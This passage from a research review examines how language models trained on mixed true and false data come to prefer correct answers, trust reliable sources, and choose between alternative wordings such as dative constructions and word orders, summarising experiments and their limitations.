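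*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) also supports the contrast between independent and systematic errors. It trained a model on problems with numbers of up to ten digits, then on the model's own answers to problems with longer numbers. When the researchers added 19-digit problems with random false answers, the model performed well even with up to 80% of the answers corrupted. Its own mistakes did more harm than random ones in data of similar accuracy, presumably because they followed a pattern. Neither study measured how the model divided its probability between the correct answer and all possible false ones, so they support Krestnikov's results on generation more than the nine-point preference.

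### The selector experiment

A random error is harder to predict than a coherent one, needs more bits to describe, and can take many forms. Krestnikov's selector experiment tries to isolate predictability by keeping the scored list of false answers the same and changing the rule (the selector) that picks one of them for the corpus.

The experimenter fixes a table with one offset for each digit from 0 to 9, and the selector picks the offset for the last digit of the first number in the problem. If the offset for 7 is +6, the corpus gives 384 instead of 378 for 27 × 14, and 570 instead of 564 for 47 × 12. A model that learns the table and the position of the relevant digit can predict the false answer to a problem it has never seen.

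Two harder selectors add the last digits of two or three numbers in the problem and use the last digit of the sum. For 27 × 14, the selector that adds two digits gets 7 + 4 = 11, so it uses the offset for 1. Another selector adds all the numbers in the problem and uses the result to choose from the whole list of about 17 or 18 possible false answers. No model learned this selector, although it is fully deterministic. For comparison, other models were trained on false answers chosen at random or produced by one coherent rule.

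About half the solutions in each corpus were correct. Krestnikov tested the models on some 2,500 new problems and compared completions of equal length, with these results:

| How the corpus chose the false answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By one coherent rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
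| By two digits | 48.6% | 49.2% | – | – | – |
| By three digits | 47.6% | 48.8% | – | – | – |
| By all the numbers | 56.1% | 54.8% | – | 53.2% | 54.6% |

The baseline is 50%, or at most 51.3% after a small correction. The correct answer's share was roughly 55–57% when the choice of false answer was unpredictable, but fell to 43–45% when the model could learn that choice from one digit. The difference persisted up to three billion parameters. Models trained only on correct solutions scored above 96% at every size, so leakage was small.

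Predictability may account for only about half of the difference. The one-, two- and three-digit selectors all use the same ten offsets, whereas the random choice uses the longer list. At 474 million parameters, the models appear to have learned almost nothing about the three-digit selector, yet the correct answer's share was 48.8%, about the same as the baseline. Moving from a selector the model can learn to one it cannot raised the share by 5.4 points with the same number of offsets. The share in the random condition was about six points higher still, which may be due to the larger variety of false answers. Krestnikov acknowledges that, for this reason, the all-numbers selector is not a matched comparison.

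#### Why the correct answer still wins

With the one-digit selector, the correct answer's share falls below 50%, but the correct answer is still more probable than the false answer the selector picks. At 474 million parameters, it held 64.2% of the two answers' combined probability. If we treat the averages as one typical problem, the correct answer has about 43% of the total probability, the selected false answer 24%, and all other false answers 32%.

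The model gives the selected false answer roughly twelve times as much probability as a typical alternative, so it has learned something about the selector. If it had fully learned the selector, it would give the correct and selected answers 50% each and the others nothing. Because the others still get some probability, a share below 50% for the correct answer doesn't mean that the model would usually write the selected false answer.

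#### Two explanations for the fall

One explanation is that the model shifts probability from the truth to a false system when that system is predictable. This would fit a revised version of the compression account, in which random errors take extra information to encode because the model has to specify which one appears, and a learnable selector makes that information unnecessary. The selector determines which false answer goes with a problem, but whether a given solution will be true or false remains as unpredictable as a coin toss. This account therefore works only if the source-assignment term in the formula covers the choice among false answers.

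The other explanation is that the model predicts the correct answers with less certainty. If its prediction for 27 × 14 is uncertain, it will spread probability over numbers near the correct answer, 378, and some of those numbers are on the list of false answers. The correct share can then fall even if the model is no more likely to follow the false system. The two conditions also used different problems, so their models may not have learned arithmetic equally well.

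The surviving measurements are ratios, so they can't distinguish these explanations. Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.40 and the listed false answers 0.52 in total, while another gives them 0.08 and 0.104. Both have a correct share of 43.5%, but the second puts most of its probability on other strings and has learned much less about the problem. Krestnikov proposes a repeat that saves the absolute probabilities, which could distinguish the two cases. Chance differences between the problems seem unlikely to produce the same gap at five model sizes, but learning the false pattern could itself interfere with learning arithmetic.

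### Replacing names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov also tested whether the contrast holds in natural text by replacing names, places, dates and other entities in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. Coherent substitution uses one mapping throughout, so Paris might become Lima in every paragraph, while random substitution gives each occurrence its own replacement. The models had 3.5 million to 86 million parameters.

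With coherent substitution, the models favoured the original paragraph in 45.9–48.7% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected from frequency alone. So the models didn't prefer the truth to a consistently applied false account, in real prose as in algebra. The altered paragraphs were about 28 characters longer on average, which would usually make them less probable, so length doesn't explain this result.

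With random substitution, the models gave the original paragraph a higher probability than the altered one in 69.5–71.5% of comparisons, but this is not evidence that they prefer the truth. The paragraphs contain a median of eight entities. If each entity had only ten possible replacements, a paragraph with eight would have 100 million altered versions. A model that gave half its probability to the original and divided the rest among these versions would give the original the higher probability in almost every comparison. The baseline is therefore close to 100%, well above the models' scores.

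Krestnikov tried to avoid this problem by using paragraphs with a single entity, where a program could list every replacement. Each paragraph still had about 2,764 false versions. Even a model trained only on the original text gave the correct version just 5.6% of the total probability, because small probabilities on thousands of plausible names add up. This leaves no usable test on natural text for the preference against random errors.

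### How far to trust the result

Krestnikov's study is a single-author preprint that nobody else appears to have repeated yet. All the evidence that models prefer the truth to random errors comes from one family of formal mathematics problems, with two to four seeds in most conditions. The models with more than a billion parameters saw less than half of their corpus on average, so longer training might change their results. But Krestnikov has published the code and corpora, and has withdrawn three claims from the first version after better controls contradicted them: that preference rises with description length, that models prefer coherent errors to the truth, and that the effect appears at every size.

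Other work on contradictory text mostly starts from pretrained models. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies in different styles. After fine-tuning on both, LLaMA-2-7B favoured facts from newspaper-style text over those from novel-style text in 63.9% of comparisons, and facts from correctly spelled text over those from misspelled text in 59.5%. Each fact had only two versions, so mass splitting was not a problem. A model can therefore favour one of two equally common claims when they differ in presentation. Krestnikov's mathematics problems largely exclude such differences.

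In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied conflicts between facts a model has learned, rather than between its knowledge and its prompt. They knew of only two notable earlier studies of such conflicts. They continued the pretraining of four models on 2,000 invented biographies, half of which had a contradictory version that named, for instance, a different university. GPT-2 XL trained with the contradictions narrowed down its answer as confidently as GPT-2 XL trained without them until about layer 40 of 48, then became less certain. The other three models also showed the conflict only in their last layers.

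The researchers then replaced some of the conflicted model's activations with those from the conflict-free model to try to change its answer. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the best replacement succeeded in 61.9% of the invented conflicts but only 42.5% of conflicts involving real facts. The gap was wider in two of the other models. Pham and colleagues found that individual components devoted to one of the competing facts were much more common in the invented cases. Models may store real contradictions in a more tangled way, which is a reason to be cautious about treating invented corpora as stand-ins for the web.

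False statements on the web also often sound more plausible than true ones. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models follow truth or plausibility by showing them examples of obviously true and false claims, then asking about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. During pretraining, the models switched back and forth between tracking what was true and what only sounded true, so a single checkpoint could be misleading about which one a model had learned to favour.

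## How does a model come to trust one source or context over another?

A model trained only to predict text can learn to treat some sources as more reliable than others, because recognizing early what kind of text it is reading can lower its loss on the rest. Reliable statements tend to occur together, as do unreliable ones. A website that is wrong about the moon landing is probably also wrong about vaccines. Krestnikov tested whether models prefer correct answers when correct and incorrect ones are equally frequent, but the mathematics corpora gave the models no such clue, because nothing in a problem showed whether its solution would be correct.

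### How one false statement changes the next prediction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reduced this idea to sequences of four parts: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. Each subject has one correct attribute. For each sequence, a program either gives both subjects their correct attributes, with probability ρ, or draws both attributes at random from the full list.

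Suppose the subjects are France, Japan, Egypt and Peru, the attributes are their capitals, and 80% of sequences are true. A model that knows the capitals has to continue "France Paris Japan". "Paris" follows "France" in every true sequence and in a quarter of the random ones, so the probability that this sequence is a true one rises from 80% to

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2\times\frac{1}{4}}\approx 0.94$$

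The best probability for "Tokyo" is then 0.94 + 0.06 × ¼, or about 96%. "France Cairo Japan" cannot come from a true sequence, so all four capitals are equally likely and "Tokyo" gets only 25%. A model that ignored the first pair would give "Tokyo" 85% in both cases. Its average loss on the last token would be 0.59, compared with 0.40 for a model that used the first pair.

The errors in this corpus are random, so an earlier falsehood makes the model less certain without pointing it to any particular false answer. How much the model gains from tracking truth depends on the mix of sequences. When there are many possible attributes, the saving on the last token approaches

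$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

This is one bit when half the sequences are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

To check whether falsehoods cluster in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Only 2.1% of the events with definite labels were false, but two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is fairly weak support, because the labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a planned strike never took place would contain a "false" event.

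### A one-layer model that separates true from false

Many studies have found that large models represent true and false statements differently, and that a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations, can detect the difference. The probe's weights define a direction along which true and false statements separate. Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to know how such a direction could arise, so they built a one-layer transformer simple enough that they could read its weights directly. Each subject and attribute has its own entry in the model's activations, and the layer mixes information from all the tokens so far equally.

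During training, the model first learns to raise the score of "Paris" when it reads "France". It then learns to subtract the entry for France at the same time. When it reads "Paris", it does the reverse, adding the entry for France and lowering the score of "Paris". If we set all these changes to the same size, they cancel for a true pair but not for a false one:

$$(\text{Paris}-\text{France})+(\text{France}-\text{Paris})=0$$

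$$(\text{Paris}-\text{France})+(\text{Egypt}-\text{Cairo})\neq 0$$

The false pair leaves four extra entries of size one, which together have length 2. If the rest of the activations have length 1, the total length is 1 after a true pair and √5, or about 2.2, after a false one. The model then applies layer normalisation, a standard step that divides the activations by their length. After a false pair, this division shrinks the other activations, including the score for "Tokyo", by more than half, so the next prediction is less confident. The leftover score for "Paris" also raises its total to match the score for "Tokyo".

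Normalisation also produces the truth direction. It makes an entry that starts out the same in every sequence, such as the one marking the position, larger after a true pair than after a false one, so that entry alone is enough to tell them apart. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate all true and false pairs in this model.

The next experiment used a less restricted version of the model, which learned its own token representations and could choose which earlier tokens to use. The data had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the sequences were true. Training was repeated with five seeds. Learning happened in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, the model memorised the facts and gave the correct attribute a probability near 100%, even after a false pair. A probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500 batches,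 or roughly a million examples. The model's confidence after false pairs fell at about the same time.

The second phase came later when false sequences were rarer, as expected from the smaller benefit, but it still came when only one sequence in a thousand was false. When every sequence was true, the less restricted model never developed the direction, probably because it learned to ignore the first pair. The simpler model, which has to use all the tokens equally, still developed it.

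In these experiments, "true" means the attribute that the corpus most often gives a subject. If the false sequences had all followed a second, equally common set of capitals, the model could have learned to tell the two sets apart, but nothing in the corpus would have marked either as true. The truth direction is therefore no reason to expect a model to prefer truth over a coherent falsehood, and Krestnikov's models showed no such preference.

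#### The check in pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases in small transformers with two to nine layers trained on simple English statements. They then tested the pretrained model Llama-3-8B on statements about the languages people speak. The correct answer to a question was about 4.5 times less probable after two false statements than after two true ones. Pushing the activations at one layer along the truth direction tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements, so the direction affects the model's answers and doesn't just correlate with them.

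The phases were less distinct in Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. After 5,000 of 143,000 steps, it completed 43.5% of the test facts correctly, and a probe for whether the context was true scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. By the end, the figures were 87.5% and 0.83. Factual recall and the truth signal had improved together, possibly because new facts kept appearing throughout training. The researchers also found no sign that normalisation creates the truth direction in this model, where it builds up gradually over many layers. The one-layer model shows one way that a truth direction can arise, but large models may well form theirs differently.

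### Personas

A model might also learn which sources resemble one another. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models group sources with similar beliefs and styles into "personas". If a model has seen that the BBC and the *New York Times* agree on many subjects and write similarly, it can use one to predict what the other would say on a subject where it has seen only one of them. This grouping could also explain why, in Li and colleagues' experiment, LLaMA-2-7B favoured facts from newspaper-style biographies over those from novel-style ones.

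To test this, Joshi and colleagues trained four-layer transformers from scratch on arithmetic equations, each starting with the name of the agent that wrote it. Each operator symbol had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction, that untruthful agents used. In one version, agents A and B used the true meanings of all four operators at least 80% of the time, and agent C did so at most 20%. In the other, each agent was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap between agents, so there was no group of truthful agents.

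Four more agents, D to G, appeared in training with only three of the four operators, and the researchers tested how the model completed their equations with the fourth. When the corpus included a truthful group, the model continued truthfully for G, which had been truthful about the other three, and untruthfully for D, which had not. Without the group, it continued untruthfully even for G, because the agent most similar to G was untruthful about the fourth operator. The model had seen the true meaning of every operator in both versions, but it extended an agent's truthfulness to a new operator only when it had also seen other agents that were truthful about all four operators.

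Joshi and colleagues also looked for both the true and the false answer in the model's activations just before it answered. Linear probes recovered the true answer in 92–100% of cases, depending on the agent, and the false one in 79–96%. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation recovered it less often, at 45–48% and about 25%. The model seems to compute both answers and then output one depending on the agent, so further training could change which answer it gives without teaching it any new facts.

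The researchers found some evidence of this in Alpaca, a pretrained model fine-tuned to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it further on true answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and then asked it unrelated questions from the same test. The share of answers that an automatic judge rated truthful rose from 39.0% to 74.4%. Training on false answers lowered it to 9.8%, and training on ordinary trivia questions didn't raise it. Some of the gain could come from the model learning to answer "no", which is often right in TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error, but training on false answers still lowered it to 30.7%.

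The task is easier in the arithmetic experiment than in real text because every equation starts by naming the agent. Ravfogel and colleagues' corpus has no names or differences in style, so their model must infer a source's reliability by comparing the source's first statement with facts the model has memorised.

### Learning from reliable and unreliable tags

In both of these experiments, the model sees a clue about the source when it makes its prediction. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, asked whether a source's record could also change what a model learns from that source's later statements. They called the effect implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned without being designed to.

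The main experiment fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model, on questions about 4,000 famous people. Random strings such as "xyz" replaced the people's names, and separate definitions stated which string stood for which person. Each definition began with a tag that was also a random string, so it had no meaning before the experiment.

In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and questions together. Definitions with the reliable tag matched the questions. For example, if "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched, so an alias defined as Socrates might, in the questions, belong to someone who had lived in the United Kingdom. There were about 1,000 people for each tag. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions, all of them correct, for about 320 new people per tag. It then answered questions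 about the new people without seeing the tags.

The model answered questions about people better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The effect was small but significant over 20 seeds, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. Training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict both about equally well but used those with the reliable tag more when answering.

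The researchers also varied how often the reliable tag was right and the unreliable tag wrong. At 50%, the tags made no difference. At 95%, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though it had seen questions that contradicted the false definitions. In this case, the model gave more weight to the source's general record than to direct evidence about the claim.

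Among Pythia models, the effect became noticeable only at about one billion parameters. It also appeared in other pretrained models, including Llama-2-7B. The researchers think size matters because detecting a wrong definition requires knowledge of who Socrates was. To remove this requirement, they trained a 70-million-parameter model from scratch on a simpler task. Each alias stood for a number from 0 to 99, and each question tested whether that number was on a list of eight. The effect appeared again over 50 seeds, which shows that it doesn't require pretraining, but it was weak. It also depended on the model having few questions to learn from. With more than the original 12 per alias, the model could reach 99% accuracy on new questions without using the definitions.

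Nobody has a full explanation for the effect. The first stage may change the model so that learning a definition with the reliable tag also improves its answers to the related questions. The researchers measured how each training example would change the parameters, and found that definitions and their questions would change them in more similar directions when the tag was reliable. Alternatively, the model may store the two kinds of definition differently and learn to retrieve only the reliable kind. It probably doesn't look up the tag when answering, because linear probes on its activations failed to predict which tag an alias had carried.

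### Source labels and junk data

Labels can also affect how much a model learns in the first place. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They estimated that models of many sizes could store about two bits of this information per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit after seeing it 100 times.

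They then mixed the biographies with junk that made up seven eighths of the training text. The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or never. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the junk cut the models' capacity for useful facts to about a twentieth. When every useful biography began with the same special token, capacity fell only by half. With 300 exposures, capacity fell to a third without the token, but adding the token eliminated the loss. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm, presumably because the models quickly learned it.

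Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token marking useful text to a web address such as wikipedia.org and conclude that models can work out by themselves which websites are worth learning from. That is plausible, but their token marked the useful text perfectly, and no web address does that. Their junk text was also no less true than the useful text, only too rare to learn, so the result concerns how useful a source is for prediction rather than how accurate it is.

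Developers have since tried source labels in ordinary pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put web addresses in front of documents and removed them near the end of training, so that the finished model could work without them. This sped up pretraining by as much as 33%, though the researchers don't know why. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that with detailed labels, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched one trained on 100 billion without labels, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model, which uses 11 billion parameters for each token, whose training documents were preceded by their type, language, subject area and source.

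*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels made models trained on artificial languages worse at inferring the kind of text from a short passage. This fits the mechanism described above, since inferring the source improves a model's predictions less when a label is always provided.

### Is this trust, or only prediction?

Ravfogel and colleagues' model and Joshi and colleagues' model may only be predicting how a certain kind of text continues, much as a person can predict what a horoscope will say without believing it. Each has the earlier statement or the agent's name in its context when it makes a prediction, so conditioning on that context is enough to explain the results.

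A better test of trust is to train a model on new claims from two sources, then ask about those claims in neutral wording that mentions neither source. If the model only conditions on context, it should use both sources' claims equally. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran this test in their second stage, and their model used one source's claims more than the other's. By this standard, their result is the best evidence here for something like trust.

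The researchers also suggest that the model may have learned that one tag means "is" and the other "is not". If so, it has learned the meaning of a word rather than judged the sources. In addition, when asked directly for names, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. The researchers can't explain this, but it suggests that much of the difference between the two original tags may come from the model discounting the unreliable one rather than trusting the reliable one.

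Questions with only two possible answers could show whether a model ignores an unreliable source or treats its claims as false. When an alias could belong to any of thousands of people, learning that it isn't Marie Curie's is almost useless, so a model that ignores the unreliable tag looks much like one that reads it as "not". With two possible answers, a source that is always wrong reveals the right one. A model that ignores the source would score 50%, and one that reverses its claims would score 100%. The experiment should also include a source that is right half the time, because a model that weighs sources by their record would ignore it.

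*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) ran a similar test on two larger models, one Gemma and one Qwen, by stating a source's reliability in the prompt. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a predictor with a given accuracy had picked a certain option. At 25% accuracy, which is chance, the hint should have had no effect, and at 0% it should have made the option less likely. In both cases, the models moved substantially towards the hinted option. They also moved further towards it at 1% than at 5%. These models responded more to the presence of the hint than to its source's record, although a record stated in a prompt may work differently from one learned in training.

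A model that discounts bad sources may still judge reliability poorly. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that separates misjudging a news site's reliability from judging it correctly but not using that judgement. The study itself tests how far trust based on an informant's track record extends. It gives fictional informants identical records, then compares their influence on natural and spiritual explanations of the same event. Joshi and colleagues' fourth operator is a small version of this test.

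## Where does a preference between two wordings come from?

When two wordings make the same claim, a model's preference between them comes partly from examples of those wordings in its corpus and partly from patterns in the rest of the language. Researchers have separated these sources by training otherwise identical models on edited versions of one corpus, a method called controlled rearing.

### The dative alternation

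English speakers can say "gave the dog a bone" or "gave a bone to the dog". Linguists call this choice the dative alternation, and they call the dog the recipient and the bone the theme. The double-object form puts the recipient first, and the prepositional form puts the theme first. People tend to put the shorter phrase first, so most would rather say "Maria sent it to the neighbour who fixed her bicycle" than "Maria sent the neighbour who fixed her bicycle it". They also tend to mention living things before objects.

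A model could learn to put short phrases first from direct evidence, which is the datives themselves. It could also learn this from indirect evidence, which is the rest of the language, because short phrases tend to come early in many kinds of English sentences.

Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, trained models on about 88 million words from BabyLM, a text collection meant to be closer in size to what a person encounters. They used the design of OPT-125M, a 12-layer transformer with roughly 125 million parameters, and trained three seeds for each version of the corpus. For the test, they took 2,000 datives from text the models had not seen, half in each form, and rewrote each one in the other form. They scored each pair as

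$$\text{score}=\frac{\ln P(\text{double-object sentence})}{n_1}-\frac{\ln P(\text{prepositional sentence})}{n_2}$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two sentences. Dividing by length makes up for the extra "to" or "for" in the prepositional form. A higher score means a stronger preference for the double-object form.

The researchers then correlated the scores with the logarithm of the recipient's length divided by the theme's. A negative correlation means the model tends to put the recipient first when it is the shorter phrase. On the normal corpus, the correlation was −0.43, so the models had learned the human tendency. Their average preferences for 155 verbs also correlated at 0.50 with people's ratings, not far below the 0.59 for GPT-2 small, which was trained on far more text.

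### Editing the datives

Yao and colleagues edited the datives in four ways. In the balanced corpus, every dative appeared in both forms, so the length of the phrases no longer predicted their order. In the reversed corpus, every dative appeared only in the form its writer had not chosen. A third corpus had no datives, and the fourth also left out similar sentences in which two phrases follow the verb, such as "sprayed the paint on the wall".

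| Training corpus | Correlation with length | Regression coefficient for length |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.43 | −0.174 |
| Datives balanced | −0.33 | −0.081 |
| Datives removed | −0.24 | −0.048 |
| Datives and similar sentences removed | −0.22 | −0.056 |
| Datives reversed | 0.03 | −0.012 |

The correlations come from the seed with the lowest loss, while the regression uses all three seeds and accounts for animacy and differences between verbs. Every coefficient except the one for reversed datives differs significantly from zero.

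Direct evidence matters, since every edit to the datives weakened the preference. But about half of the correlation remained in models trained without datives, so some of the preference must come from other sentences. Swapping the order of the phrases in the datives removed the preference but did not reverse it, even though the longer phrase now tended to come first.

Balanced datives contain no length pattern, yet models trained on them had a stronger preference than models that had seen no datives, so these figures don't divide the preference neatly into a direct and an indirect share. Perhaps a model has to see some datives to learn how they work before it can consistently apply a general habit to them, but the experiment doesn't test this.

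The result also depends on finding the datives. Yao and colleagues used a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and then checked 4,000 supposedly dative-free sentences by hand. They found one dative, in which a professor received "divers and sundry medicines" and the parser had mistaken "professor divers" for a compound noun. At that rate, the nine million or so remaining sentences would contain about 2,250 datives. To offset them, the researchers added 2,250 counterexamples, real datives rewritten in the opposite form, to the balanced corpus and to both corpora without datives. They call 2,250 a conservative upper bound, but an estimate based on one example could easily be several times too low. Hidden datives may therefore explain a little of the remaining preference.

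### Reordering the whole language

If the general order of English is responsible for the rest, changing that order should change the preference even in a model that has never seen a dative. To test this, Yao and colleagues took the corpus without datives or similar sentences and rearranged every sentence in it. In "He uses a fork to eat the green melon", three phrases depend on the verb "uses": "he", "a fork" and "to eat the green melon". A program sorted the phrases that depend on each word by length, with the shortest first in one corpus and the longest first in another. In a third corpus, it chose between these two orders at random for each word. In a fourth, it put the longest phrases first and each word after everything that depends on it, which gives "the green melon to eat a fork he uses". Some languages with verbs at the end, such as Japanese, favour putting long phrases first.

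The preference shifted in the expected order. The regression coefficient for length was −0.064 for models trained on a corpus with the shortest phrases first, −0.017 with random order, 0.010 with the longest first, and 0.055 with the longest first and verbs last. Only the first and last coefficients differ significantly from zero. The models trained on the corpus with verbs last preferred to put the longer phrase first in a construction that was almost absent from their training data.

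Yao and colleagues tested whether the preference was weaker only because rearranged text is harder to learn. They measured each model's perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, on 10,000 held-out sentences rearranged in the same way as its training corpus. The longest-first models predicted their text better than the random-order models but had a weaker short-first preference. The reversal in the last condition is also evidence against poor learning as the explanation, because a model that had merely learned badly should have no consistent preference.

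### Animacy depends on the verb

The results for animacy were weaker. On the normal corpus, models seemed to favour putting living recipients first, but the overall effect was not significant and depended heavily on the verb. They preferred "write me a letter" to "write a letter to me", but "leave it to me" to "leave me it". Balancing or reversing the datives changed this pattern for certain verbs, so their preferences depended on direct evidence. Removing the datives left a similar but somewhat weaker pattern, so the models must have learned something about individual verbs from other kinds of sentence. The researchers didn't trace which ones. The test was also less suited to animacy than to length, because recipients were living things in 95% of the double-object datives and 71% of the prepositional ones, which left few inanimate recipients for comparison.

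### Learning a rare construction from common ones

Datives are common, so a model normally has plenty of direct evidence about them. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) studied a much rarer construction, as in "a beautiful five days", where "a" introduces a plural noun. Their program found it in only 2,448 of the 11.5 million sentences in BabyLM. They counted a model's answer as correct only if it preferred the real phrase to all four broken versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days", which would happen 6.25% of the time by guessing.

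Models trained on the full corpus were right about 70% of the time. When the researchers removed every example of the construction they could find, accuracy fell to 47%, still far above chance. Models that only count sequences of up to four words scored 0% even with the full corpus. The researchers also trained models on a corpus in which they had rewritten the examples in an order like "five beautiful a days". These models reached only 37% accuracy on the artificial order, but 43% on the real construction, which they had not seen.

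Misra and Mahowald then looked for the indirect evidence by removing related constructions as well. Removing phrases like "a few days" and sentences like "five miles is a long way", which treat a plural amount as a single unit, made the unseen construction less probable. Removing a larger amount of random text had a smaller effect. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" hardly mattered, although they seem like an obvious basis for learning the construction.

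In BabyLM, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do. Another edit made the two equally common, which lowered the scores considerably. It also lowered the scores of the simple four-word models, so part of the preference for "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful" may come from ordinary word-sequence statistics. All of these removals mattered less when the corpus still contained the construction itself, which suggests that direct evidence can partly make up for missing indirect evidence. Models generally learned more from direct examples with many different adjectives and nouns than from examples that repeated the same ones.

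### Filtering a corpus for other constructions

*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) applied the same approach, called filtered-corpus training, to a wide range of grammatical patterns. Each model trained on a corpus without examples of one pattern, then chose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that tested that pattern. Accuracy generally fell only slightly. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design that reads text one word at a time, handled the missing examples as well as transformers did, although they were worse at predicting text overall. This kind of generalisation therefore doesn't depend on features unique to transformers.

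Filtering shows that indirect evidence exists but doesn't identify it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for it without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They then used influence functions to estimate how much giving each sentence more weight in training would strengthen the model's preference for the grammatical sentence in test pairs. Influence functions compare the parameter change that training on a sentence would produce with the change that would strengthen the preference. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they set aside direct examples and removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus.

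Retraining the models without the influential training sentences lowered accuracy on new test pairs more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The influential sentences often shared part of the tested structure. For instance, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped models choose "themselves" over "itself" in longer sentences with a relative clause between the subject and the verb.

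For five patterns, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 direct examples and found that this did less damage than removing indirect ones. The comparison is biased towards indirect evidence, because they chose the direct examples at random but the indirect ones for their influence. Some direct examples may also have slipped through the filters, since nobody checked the remaining sentences by hand. The largest losses tended to be in patterns the models had barely learned, so some may reflect fragile habits rather than grammar.

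Removing direct evidence can even help. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* found no consistent effect of removing it, and suggests this may be because filtering also changes the rest of the corpus. Direct examples of how English forms questions tend to be complex sentences, so removing them leaves simpler text that may be easier to learn from. Removing examples of one pattern also makes every other pattern relatively more common.

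Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, reduced this problem by rewriting sentences instead of deleting them. Wherever a noun had several modifiers, as in "two fluffy dogs", they replaced the sentence with versions that had only one, such as "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs". Models trained on this corpus still preferred the usual order to reversals like "fluffy two dogs" in 70–76% of test pairs, and increasing their size from 52 million to 350 million parameters didn't improve this. The researchers considered whether the models place adjectives next to nouns because those words are more strongly associated, but the strength of association didn't predict the models' preferences. The models' preference was strongest for phrases like "these two dogs", whereas in comparable experiments people's preference is usually strongest for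 phrases like "these fluffy dogs". The models may therefore arrive at a similar order for different reasons.

### Word pairs and memorisation

For some wordings, the preference seems to come almost entirely from direct evidence, meaning how often each version has been encountered. People say "peanut butter and jelly" and "bread and butter" much more often than the reverse. They have also learned general tendencies, such as putting short words before long ones, which guide them when a pair is unfamiliar. Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, tested whether language models use these tendencies too. For each of 594 word pairs, they measured how often each order occurs in a huge collection of books and which order the general tendencies favour. They compared both measures with the preferences of eight pretrained models, from 124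 million to 70 billion parameters.

In every model, the order found in books predicted the preference, especially for common pairs, while the general tendencies had no detectable effect. *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that large models reliably prefer the conventional order across languages, but the strength of their preference matches the strength of the convention less consistently.

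Repetition probably helps explain the contrast with datives. Word pairs are short, fixed phrases that may occur thousands of times, so a model can learn each one. The phrases in a dative vary far more, so a model will rarely have seen a particular combination and must rely on broader patterns. Adjective order may fall between the two. Yao and colleagues cite *Black Big Boxes* (2024) to support the claim that both direct and indirect evidence contribute to a preference for "big black boxes" over "black big boxes".

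Houghton and colleagues didn't train their own models or know exactly how often each pair had appeared in training. They point out that a model might have learned the general tendencies but not use them for pairs it has already seen. Controlled rearing could settle this. Researchers could remove a set of word pairs from a corpus, train a small model on the rest and test whether it still puts the shorter word first.

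### Does the architecture prefer human languages?

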